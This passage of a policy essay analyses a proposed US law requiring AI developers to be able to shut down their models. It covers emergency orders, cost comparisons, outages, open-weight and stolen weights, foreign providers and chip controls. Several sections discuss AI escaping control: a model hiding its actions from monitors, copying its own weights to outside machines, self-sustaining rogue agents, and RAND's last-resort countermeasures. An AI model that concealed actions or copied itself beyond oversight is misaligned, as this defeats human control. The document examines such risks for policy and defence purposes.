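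An emergency order must be "proportionate" to the incident, and it "may include" the four compulsory actions. This wording allows the secretary to order throttling instead. But a developer that had never built a way to throttle its model might be unable to comply at short notice, leaving officials with roughly the all-or-nothing choice that Lieu complained about after the June directive.

Under the bill, whether an order is proportionate also depends on the incident and not on the disruption the order would cause. Suppose a model hides some of its actions from its monitors while 400 hospitals are using it to read scans. A full shutdown might be proportionate to the concealment and still hurt more patients than the concealment would have. The secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

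A court might read "proportionate" broadly enough to cover the hospitals. Congress could avoid the question by telling the secretary to choose the least disruptive measure likely to contain the danger. It should not require officials to try lighter measures first, because a failed attempt could leave no time for a stronger measure.

Users would also get little warning. The bill requires the developer to tell them about an order and how it might affect them, but only after the order arrives, so the service could stop before they hear about it. The bill doesn't require the developer to offer them a backup.

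### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose criminals have found a way to make a popular model break into small companies' networks. Officials can do nothing, throttle the model, disable its ability to run code, or shut it down. All the figures here are invented. If the attacks would do $30 million of harm a day, the daily costs look like this:

| Measure | Cost to users | Share of harm prevented | Harm that remains | Total |
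|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | $30 million | $30 million |
| Throttle | $5 million | 50% | $15 million | $20 million |
| Disable the capability | $12 million | 90% | $3 million | $15 million |
| Full shutdown | $60 million | 100% | $0 | $60 million |

Disabling the capability is cheapest. Full shutdown is the worst choice of all here, twice as expensive as leaving the attacks alone.

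The cheapest option depends on how much harm the attacks would do. If they would do *h* million dollars of harm a day, the daily cost in millions of dollars is *h* for doing nothing, 5 + 0.5*h* for throttling, 12 + 0.1*h* for disabling the capability, and 60 for full shutdown. Doing nothing is therefore cheapest when the harm is below $10 million a day, throttling from $10 million to $17.5 million, disabling from $17.5 million to $480 million, and full shutdown above that. Disabling is cheapest over such a wide range because it prevents nine-tenths of the harm and costs users a fifth as much as a shutdown.

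Officials will seldom know *h*, so they should use its expected value, which can be far from the most likely figure. Say there is a 95% chance that the harm is $30 million a day and a 5% chance that the criminals have got into a payment network, where they would do $10 billion of harm a day. The expected harm is about $529 million a day. Disabling the capability would then cost about $65 million a day in total, against $60 million for a full shutdown, so officials should shut the model down even though they will probably learn that they didn't need to.

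Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. If there is an 80% chance that the warning is false and a 20% chance of $30 million in harm a day, the expected harm is $6 million a day, and waiting is the cheapest option.

Investigating is worth a lot in the payment-network case. Suppose investigators can determine within a day whether the harm is the smaller or the larger one. From the second day, officials would disable the capability if it is the smaller and keep the model off if it is the larger, at an average cost of about $17 million a day. Leaving the model off without investigating would cost $60 million a day. So a severe first order can make sense if someone must review it very soon, which the Lieu-Moran bill doesn't guarantee.

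The 90% figure is also a guess. At $30 million of harm a day, throttling becomes the better choice if disabling the capability prevents less than about 73% of the harm. The figure might well fall below 73% if the model can find another way to run code.

In the example, harm also builds up evenly each day, which isn't always true. If a model is about to copy its weights to a stranger's computer, it may need only a few minutes, and a measure that blocks nine in ten attempts may not help, because one successful copy could do all the harm. In such a case the developer should stop the system first and assess the effect on users later.

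### What disruption has cost so far

Nobody seems to have measured what a day without a major AI model would cost. The best evidence of how much daily work depends on these models comes from programming, because developers leave public records. By the end of March 2026, one public dataset held about 1.57 million proposed code changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had helped write.

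The June directive showed what some of these people did when they lost their model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable before it went offline and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The Fable users switched models within a day, mostly to Opus 4.8. The share of their changes that went into the finished project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true difference could be zero. They proposed about five changes a day during the suspension, roughly as many as before Fable came out.

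This is fairly good evidence that an earlier version can replace a newer one with little loss. But the developers had had access to Fable for only three days, so they are unlikely to have come to depend on it. In a sample that Hua checked, developers approved 95% of the proposed changes that they had written themselves, so a fall in quality might not show up. Opus 4.8 also stayed online throughout, and an order covering all of a company's models would have removed the fallback that most of the developers used.

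Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied developers during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and also found little damage. Experienced developers' total output did not change systematically, though they did slightly worse at routine jobs such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban. AI tools were much weaker then, so the study probably understates the damage a ban would do now.

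Ordinary outages make more than one model unavailable at a time. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic's services failed twice, for about two hours in the morning and two and a half in the afternoon (UTC), according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. The first failure stopped people logging in to the chatbot and to Claude Code. The second also affected the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the models. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reported 2,895 complaints on the tracking site Downdetector, compared with the usual two, but complaint numbers are a poor measure of economic damage.

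An earlier version of Claude would not have helped someone who couldn't log in. A second supplier might not have been enough either, because Microsoft 365 was having its own outage around that time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported problems connecting their products to Microsoft's. A business that used Claude to handle its email and kept ChatGPT as a backup could have found neither working properly.

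People also watch agents less closely than they watch chatbots. During an August outage that affected four of Anthropic's models, one user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* warned that people running agents overnight would "find their work undone in the morning".

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million per company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Health care lost the most of any industry, at $1.94 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. Parametrix sells insurance against this sort of failure and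 published its estimate within a week, so the figures are rough.

Hospitals were studied more carefully. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%), based on scans of their internet-facing systems. Most services (58%) came back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The hospitals had done nothing wrong. An official considering an AI shutdown should expect a similar spread, in which a typical user may lose an afternoon and a few may lose most of a week.

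Losing a model is a milder problem than losing the computer it runs on, and a developer can restart a hosted model centrally. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover, and it warned insurers not to model future cloud failures on this event alone. But a shutdown order could last for weeks. If the first day without a model cost users $5.4 billion, disabling the capability in the invented example would be cheaper than a full shutdown until the harm reached almost $54 billion a day. That figure is surely too high for any single model today, but the calculation shows that the choice of measure depends as much on the cost to users as on the danger, and officials know little about either.

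### Small firms that rely on one model

Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and would suffer more if one went offline. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned of economic harm if someone triggered a kill switch "too aggressively or without clear standards". Both men work for security companies and neither gave figures.

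Guccione is probably right about firms that have built a product on one model. If a ten-person company's software sends long documents to a frontier model, a substitute model may not accept documents of that length, and the company would then have to rewrite its product while its customers waited. A company that small is also less likely than a large one to have insurance. Even for the big companies hit by CrowdStrike's update, Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses.

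A small firm that only uses a chatbot or a coding tool may be better off than a large one. Hua's developers changed models within a day, which a bank's purchasing department would struggle to do.

### The fear of using the switch

One objection to kill switches, which follows from the Collingridge dilemma, is that by the time a model is important enough to be dangerous, nobody will dare to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as models spread into more sensitive work, and thought regulators might hesitate as well as companies. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. Fable had also been out for three days in June. None of these cases shows that a company or government would switch off a model that hospitals had used for two years.

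Officials would have to weigh losses like those from the CrowdStrike outage against a forecast of harm, so they might understandably delay a shutdown. This is a good objection, and the replies to it reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

One reply is that users can prepare. ITPro's experts advise companies to list where they use AI models, identify the critical uses, and have an alternative for each. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write such plans into their contracts and make exceptions to guarantees of uninterrupted service, so that a developer isn't under pressure to restart a dangerous model. They admit that customers may ignore the advice or build poor backups. For some jobs, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they say it might be wiser to limit the AI's role from the start.

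A plan that nobody has tried is of little use. A hospital could spend one afternoon every three months scheduling operations without its AI system to find out whether anyone still knows how. It should also check that the backup doesn't rely on the same cloud company or login service as the original.

Even a rehearsed backup can fail if everyone needs it at once. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all requests and three others handle 20% each. If the largest goes offline and its customers spread out evenly, each of the others has to handle two-thirds more traffic than usual. They may not have enough computers for that, and someone would have to decide which requests to handle first, such as those from hospitals or those from students doing homework.

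Congress could also require critical users to plan for losing their AI, which the Lieu-Moran bill doesn't do. Since 2025, EU banks have had to test their continuity plans every year and prepare to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A similar rule for American hospitals and power companies would make a shutdown less frightening. It would burden a rural clinic, so the duty should probably depend on what happens when the AI fails, with no plan needed from a clinic that uses a model to draft letters.

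Partial measures are the best response to officials' nervousness about ordering a shutdown, because officials might actually use them. In the invented example, officials who could only order a full shutdown would reasonably tolerate any harm below $60 million a day. If they could also throttle the system, they would act at $10 million a day.

Exempting critical users helps in the same way. Suppose hospitals and utilities bear $25 million of the $60 million cost of a shutdown, and leaving them connected lets through only 1% of the harm. A shutdown that exempts them becomes cheaper than disabling the capability when the harm reaches about $256 million a day, instead of $480 million. Cutting them off as well makes sense only if the harm exceeds $2.5 billion a day.

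Officials and companies may choose a mild measure because it is comfortable and then find, as OpenAI did with its hacking tests in July, that it wasn't enough. Anyone who orders a partial measure should therefore write down at the same time what would make them go further, such as any new attack within 24 hours, so that they don't have to work up the courage again later.

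## Dealing with AI systems that a shutdown order cannot reach

Every measure from throttling to full shutdown requires control of the computers that run the model, and a company that receives an emergency order doesn't control other people's machines.

Copies of an AI system can get onto machines that a shutdown order cannot reach when a developer publishes the weights, when someone steals them or, in principle, when the system copies itself. A model hosted by a foreign company is a different problem, because the company could switch it off but might ignore an American order.

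### Published weights

Lieu said in August that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. In the CNBC interview, posted by his office, he called them "a difficult problem" because people can change their copies however they like, so asking the developer to fix the model would not help. He didn't rule out including them in an "alert system" later.

The bill's wording is less clear than that. A covered entity doesn't need to have developed the model it offers, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from renting out someone else's open-weight model could count as one.

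The $100 million computing test probably excludes many of these models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. At the rental price in the earlier example ($2 for 1.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations), that computing would cost less than $8 million. The homeland security secretary could lower the threshold.

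Once a model's weights are public, a website that distributes them can remove them, which stops new downloads from that site. Companies such as Fireworks and Together, which run open-weight models for customers, can stop running the model. That would affect anyone who lacks the hardware to run it themselves.

But the hardware isn't very unusual. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips. To stop a copy on a private server, the authorities would have to find the server's owner and probably get a court order.

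The best time to act is therefore before a developer publishes a model's weights. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights were published, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

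### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models soon match a closed model's abilities, shutting down the closed model may achieve little. Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches.

Epoch AI compares general ability, using an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), assessed both general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking.

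| Source and month (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
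| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's overall figure is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The figure makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look better than it is. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

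The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. On the other hand, the open-weight models may be more capable than AISI's results showed, because AISI did not try especially hard to improve their performance. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

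Suppose a company releases a closed model with a new hacking ability on 1 January, and officials shut it down on 1 March. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, anyone can get the same ability at some point between 1 May and 1 August. The order therefore interrupts access to it for two to five months at most. Attackers wouldn't have to pay more for the substitute. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it resembled.

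A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A full shutdown wastes some of that time because defenders lose the model too. It would usually be better to cut off public access and let vetted defenders keep using the model, as Commerce eventually did with Mythos in June.

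The defenders would have to work fast. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The lag matters much less if officials shut down a model because of a fault specific to it. If a model has started to hide its actions from its monitors, an open-weight model with similar skills won't necessarily do so too. Most of the covered incidents in the Lieu-Moran bill are of this kind, whereas the June directive was about what people could do with Fable. The lag is therefore a better objection to the June directive than to the bill. The lag still matters if a fault comes from training methods that many developers share, because the fault could then appear in an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

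### Stolen weights

A developer whose model weights have been stolen can't stop the thief's copy by changing its passwords. An emergency order to the developer could make things worse by taking the model away from honest customers, including those using it to defend against the thief.

The U.S. House text doesn't list a person's theft of weights as a covered incident, so a developer might not have to report the theft until the stolen copy caused a covered incident. Congress could require developers to report any theft of weights within a day.

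If someone steals an AI model and runs it on rented computers, the cloud company can close the account. Prosecutors can charge the thief under hacking and trade-secret laws, and a court can order the seizure of equipment in the United States. None of this helps much if the thief is a foreign government with its own chips.

Responding quickly to a theft matters because the thief may keep the weights secret at first. Once they are public, they are as hard to recall as weights the developer published on purpose. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online within about a week. Meta got some websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

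### Models run by foreign companies

The Lieu-Moran bill doesn't limit covered entities to American companies. A Chinese company with enough revenue would qualify, but a US court can't jail a manager in Beijing for contempt. Under the bill, the secretary can investigate abroad only where this is "consistent with applicable law".

The US government could stop Americans from using the model. A 2024 law banned app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok while its Chinese owner controlled it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Such a ban would protect American users, but it would not stop an agent on foreign servers from attacking American hospitals. Network operators could block traffic from those servers, but only until the agent switched to others.

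Washington can also restrict the company's supplies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models through distillation. On 16 November the department issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the rules as the latest step to limit China's use of those chips for training.

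Under those rules, a data centre anywhere needs a licensed supply of chips to give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That may hinder training a frontier model, but a company could stay under the limit and run more than 90 copies of GLM-5.3, at eight chips per copy. The rules are also no use in an emergency, because data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

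The company's own government has the most power. China can already suspend a public AI service, and in October it moved towards controlling model weights as well. Draft additions to its export catalogue would cover models that meet thresholds such as 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and hosted services.

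ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, before the rules were final, and that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical good. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argued that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open-weight models yet but is making clear that it can. But Beijing can't recall models already on foreign computers, and it may not want to act against a model that harms only Americans.

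### Systems that copy themselves

A system that copied its weights to machines outside its developer's control could keep running after the developer had shut down all the others. This is a good reason for the bill to treat a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a covered incident, because that may be the last point at which ordering the developer to shut the system down would stop every copy.

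Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills a model would need to sustain itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models succeeded in over 60% of these tests, up from about 5% in 2023. But the tests used simplified environments, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Models have become much better at hacking in the year or so since that judgement. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can get into another company's computers, which is only part of what a self-sustaining system would have to do.

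Such a system would also need powerful hardware, so fewer computers could run it than could run an ordinary virus. Cloud companies could delete the copies they found, and other owners could disconnect their servers. American law enforcement also has some experience removing malware from computers it doesn't own. In January 2025 the Justice Department said the FBI had used court warrants to delete malware called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States. Sekoia.io, a French cybersecurity company, had found a way to make the malware delete itself. An AI system that could change its own software would probably be harder to remove.

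Governments would first have to work out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source was a key need, because the international response depended on it. A government that misidentified the source might retaliate against an innocent country.

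### RAND's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, compares three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

| Option | How it would work | Side effects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
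| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Wrecked power grids; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings and protective equipment shield many computers |
| Internet shutdown | Disrupt the systems that direct traffic, or disconnect cables and exchanges | Disruption to finance, public safety and industrial controls | Contains the AI without removing it; the AI may find other routes |
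| AI tools | Programs use up the computing power the AI needs, or find and delete it | The tools might themselves get out of control | Speculative; the rogue AI might defeat them |

Vermeer estimated that a strong electromagnetic pulse over just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war.

The internet would be hard to switch off because nobody runs all of it. The most practical target might be the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all these servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies of the addresses had expired. But people need the names more than software does, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses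 directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks connect and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other options, partly because governments could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But people might not be able to control a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI.

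He concluded that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis, so prevention is very important. His study was preliminary and deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. The study is good evidence against relying on a global off switch, but it doesn't show that governments would be helpless against a system on a few hundred known servers. It also strengthens the case for being able to stop a model early, while all its copies are still on its developer's computers.

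### Duties on data centres and cloud companies

Congress could require large data centres and cloud companies to check who their biggest customers are, keep an emergency contact, and be able to stop a particular customer's work within an hour. This could help against published, stolen and self-copied models, because they all need hardware. The November chip rules already require data centres to check who owns their customers.

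However, a cloud company often doesn't know what its customers are running, and looking more closely could expose medical records or trade secrets. If it acted on a mistaken suspicion, it might cut off a hospital. Requiring a court order for a named account would reduce that risk but delay the shutdown. The duty also wouldn't cover foreign data centres or private servers.

Moran's argument doesn't cover these companies, because they didn't build the model. Extending it to them requires the premise that anyone who earns money from running a dangerous system shares some of its builder's responsibility. Many people accept a similar premise for banks, which must check whether their customers are laundering money.

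### Controls built into chips

Under the 2024 proposal for licences on AI chips, a chip would slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing its digital licence. In theory, this could stop a copy of a rogue AI that nobody had located. But the chip wouldn't distinguish the AI from other software, such as a weather forecasting program, so a regulator that couldn't locate the copy would also have to stop a great deal of harmless work.

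Chips already in use are another problem. Suppose every chip made from today on had the controls, the world's AI computing power doubled every year, and nobody scrapped an old chip. After two years, three-quarters of that computing power would have the controls. The remaining quarter would equal all the AI computing power in the world today, which is enough to run every current model.

Foreign buyers might also prefer chips that the US government can't switch off. That would help Chinese chipmakers and leave more of the world's computing power outside the scheme.

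Chipmakers build a powerful technology, but the danger comes mainly from what people run on the chips, so the stewardship argument alone does not support the proposal. It needs two stronger premises: that ordinary AI computing is dangerous enough to license, and that people can trust whoever controls the licences with power over almost all of that computing.

### Limits on releasing weights

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline. For an open-weight model, this review would be the government's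 last chance to prevent a dangerous release.

Open weights have advantages, though. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no developer or government can suddenly withdraw it, which matters after the events of June. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but hospitals can't.

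Limits on releasing weights might also violate the right to free speech. Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. These could include a short deadline for officials to decide and a quick appeal to a judge.

American limits would do little about releases from China, whose companies make many of the best open-weight models. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but that wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

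Limits on releasing weights follow more directly from the stewardship argument than the other proposals to extend control, because a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to control it. Taken literally, Moran's sentence is an argument against publishing any powerful model, although his own bill does not restrict publication.

A more reasonable version would weigh the danger. In the earlier invented example, a system with no switch has an expected value of −11 if the chance of disaster is 10%, but +7.9 if the chance is 1%. Publishing the weights makes no sense in the first case but may well be worthwhile in the second.

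### Agreements between governments

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If a model on a Chinese company's servers started attacking American hospitals, US officials could use the channel to ask Beijing to stop it.

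The channel doesn't oblige either government to switch anything off. A 1971 agreement between the US and the Soviet Union likewise gave neither side any control over the other's weapons. It did require each to notify the other about certain nuclear accidents, which was useful because a warning could keep an accident from looking like an attack.

A stronger agreement could set a deadline for replying, specify what evidence a government must provide, and commit both sides to stopping a system that is causing serious harm across a border. Each government would worry that the other might make false claims to hold back a competitor, or refuse to stop a system that its own spies were using. Independent inspectors could help detect false claims, but they would have to see valuable secrets.

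The stewardship argument gives some support to such an agreement, since Moran referred to "humans" keeping control, not only Americans. But the case for the agreement also depends on rival governments keeping their promises, or on each being able to check whether the other has.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a harsher way of restraining foreign projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any country that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its project, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation for an attack. This might deter a reckless government, but sabotage could start a war, especially if the saboteur had misjudged the project's purpose. The justification is national self-defence rather than a builder's responsibility for its own technology. Even successful sabotage of a data centre would not affect copies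 of the weights already stored elsewhere.

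## Estimating what a shutdown law costs developers and innovation

Developers would have to pay for a shutdown capability even if nobody ever used it. Some critics expect lost innovation to be the larger cost. In a headline about the AI Kill Switch Act, Reason predicted that the bill "will slow down innovation" without stopping rogue AI.

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for the bill. In written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer cited two essays by Will Rinehart on what AI laws might cost, but Rinehart wrote both in 2025, before this bill existed. A hypothetical budget can still show which companies the cost would noticeably affect.

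### A $20 million compliance bill

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on complying with the law.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 30 engineers and security staff at $400,000 each | $12 million |
| Separate computers for the switch, and computing time lost in drills | $3 million |
| Outside testers | $3 million |
| Lawyers, incident reports and record-keeping | $2 million |

For a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, $20 million is 4% of revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue run rate was $47 billion in May, it is about 0.04%.

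In practice a larger company would pay more, because it has more copies of its models to find and stop. If compliance costs $10 million plus 0.1% of revenue, the company at the threshold pays 2.1% of its revenue and Anthropic pays about 0.12%, so the smaller company still pays about 17 times as large a share.

Developers would do some of this spending even without a law. Anthropic could already switch off its models in June, and OpenAI has been building tools to stop its own tests. If compliance costs $20 million and a developer would have spent $12 million of that anyway, the law adds $8 million.

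The risk of a needless shutdown order is a separate cost, and it matters most to the largest developers. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an order that wrongly takes all of a company's models offline for 30 days, and the company normally keeps 40% of its revenue after paying to run them. For a company of Anthropic's size, the expected loss is about $31 million a year, which is more than the $20 million for compliance. For a company at the threshold, it is only about $330,000, so the cost of compliance is the greater concern.

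Good limits on shutdown authority also reduce what the law costs developers. If orders expired after seven days unless a judge confirmed them, and the judge refused to confirm the wrongful ones, the large company's expected loss would fall to about $7 million.

### Which costs the thresholds reduce

Critics of AI regulation usually have several costs in mind, and the Lieu-Moran thresholds reduce some of them much more than others.

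| Cost | What the thresholds do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing the switch | Exempt companies with less than $500 million in covered revenue | A heavy burden just above the line |
| Legal uncertainty | Keep most small companies out | Vague incident definitions and yearly rule changes |
| Lost investment | Spare start-ups for years | Investors' fear of a long shutdown |
| Fewer open releases | Exclude most cheaper models | Doubt for companies that both host a model and publish its weights |
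| Advantage to large incumbents | Put the direct costs on the incumbents | A disadvantage for companies that have only just qualified |
| Advantage to foreign rivals | Very little | Foreign customers' fear of depending on Washington |

A sudden threshold can discourage growth. At a 40% margin, an extra $50 million in revenue yields $20 million in profit, just enough to pay for compliance, so a company would be better off stopping just short of $500 million than earning between $500 million and $550 million. It couldn't avoid the threshold by moving sales into a subsidiary, because the bill adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. But successful AI companies seldom grow so slowly that this matters, since a company whose revenue goes from $400 million to $800 million in a year ends up well past that range.

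A start-up below the threshold pays nothing directly, though it may pay slightly more for the models it uses. If a developer of Anthropic's size passed on the full $20 million to its customers, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on that developer's models would pay about $400 more.

The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that a patchwork of rules could crush start-ups "before they even get off the ground" and entrench the largest companies. That paper is about state laws, many of which have no revenue threshold like the one in the Lieu-Moran bill. The bill instead burdens OpenAI at first and spares its small competitors.

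The complaint that developers face a patchwork of laws is still relevant. The Lieu-Moran bill would not override state safety laws, so a developer could face a federal shutdown duty and a slightly different one in California. Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but that number exaggerates the problem because most of the bills will never pass.

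The U.S. House of Representatives text slightly reduces legal risk by forgiving trivial ("de minimis") violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. The bill's instruction to consider small businesses' costs matters only if the secretary greatly lowers the revenue threshold, because the government's size limits for small software companies are in the tens of millions of dollars.

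Investors in a start-up might worry about costs it would face if it succeeded. If the start-up has a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching the threshold, its expected compliance cost is $1 million a year, beginning years from now. That shouldn't deter many people who are willing to invest in an AI start-up. An unclear government power to stop the company's only product might deter them, and the thresholds don't clarify that power.

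Lieu says his bill would not affect open-weight models, but its effect is unclear when a large company both sells access to a model and publishes its weights. The bill would require the company to be able to "shut down" the covered technology, and the company's lawyers might ask whether that includes copies on other people's computers. The safest choice would be to stop publishing weights, which would hurt universities and small firms that build on free models. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls.

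### Drones and a "false baseline of safety"

Thierer's "false baseline of safety", in which companies aim only for the legal minimum, would be a loss only if some developers already do more than the law would require and do less once it passes. Outside testers could check this by timing how long developers take to stop their models before and after the law. Thierer would have a good case if the fastest developer went from ten minutes to an hour, but not if the slowest developers improved and the fastest stayed the same.

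His argument also assumes that customers currently reward safety. If they do, a developer will still have a reason to exceed the legal minimum, unless customers start assuming that all compliant products are equally safe. That could happen, especially if the government keeps the test results secret.

The Reason article's main historical example is drones. According to the magazine, the United States required years of approvals for drones, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer told the magazine that American law forbids the drone deliveries of blood that people in parts of Africa receive, and warned that regulating AI this way could put American developers at a disadvantage. His claim about blood is too strong, since drones began carrying medical samples between hospital buildings in Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2019 with federal approval. But long approvals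 did hold back drone delivery, particularly on routes where the pilot can't see the aircraft.

The example explains less convincingly why Chinese manufacturers won. American flight rules may have reduced demand at home, but they apply equally to Chinese and American drones flown there, so they don't explain why so many Americans bought Chinese ones. Chinese manufacturers also had cheap parts and enormous factories.

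Drone operators also needed permission before they could fly many commercial routes. The Lieu-Moran bill doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so it wouldn't cause that kind of delay. A better test of Thierer's warning would be whether covered developers released models later than uncovered ones, or moved research abroad, after a shutdown law took effect.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made the argument about China in February, writing that "slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (*Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026)). He was writing about AI regulation in general, before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Whether his argument applies to their bill depends on how much it would slow developers, and a cost of 0.04% of revenue is too small to decide a race between countries.

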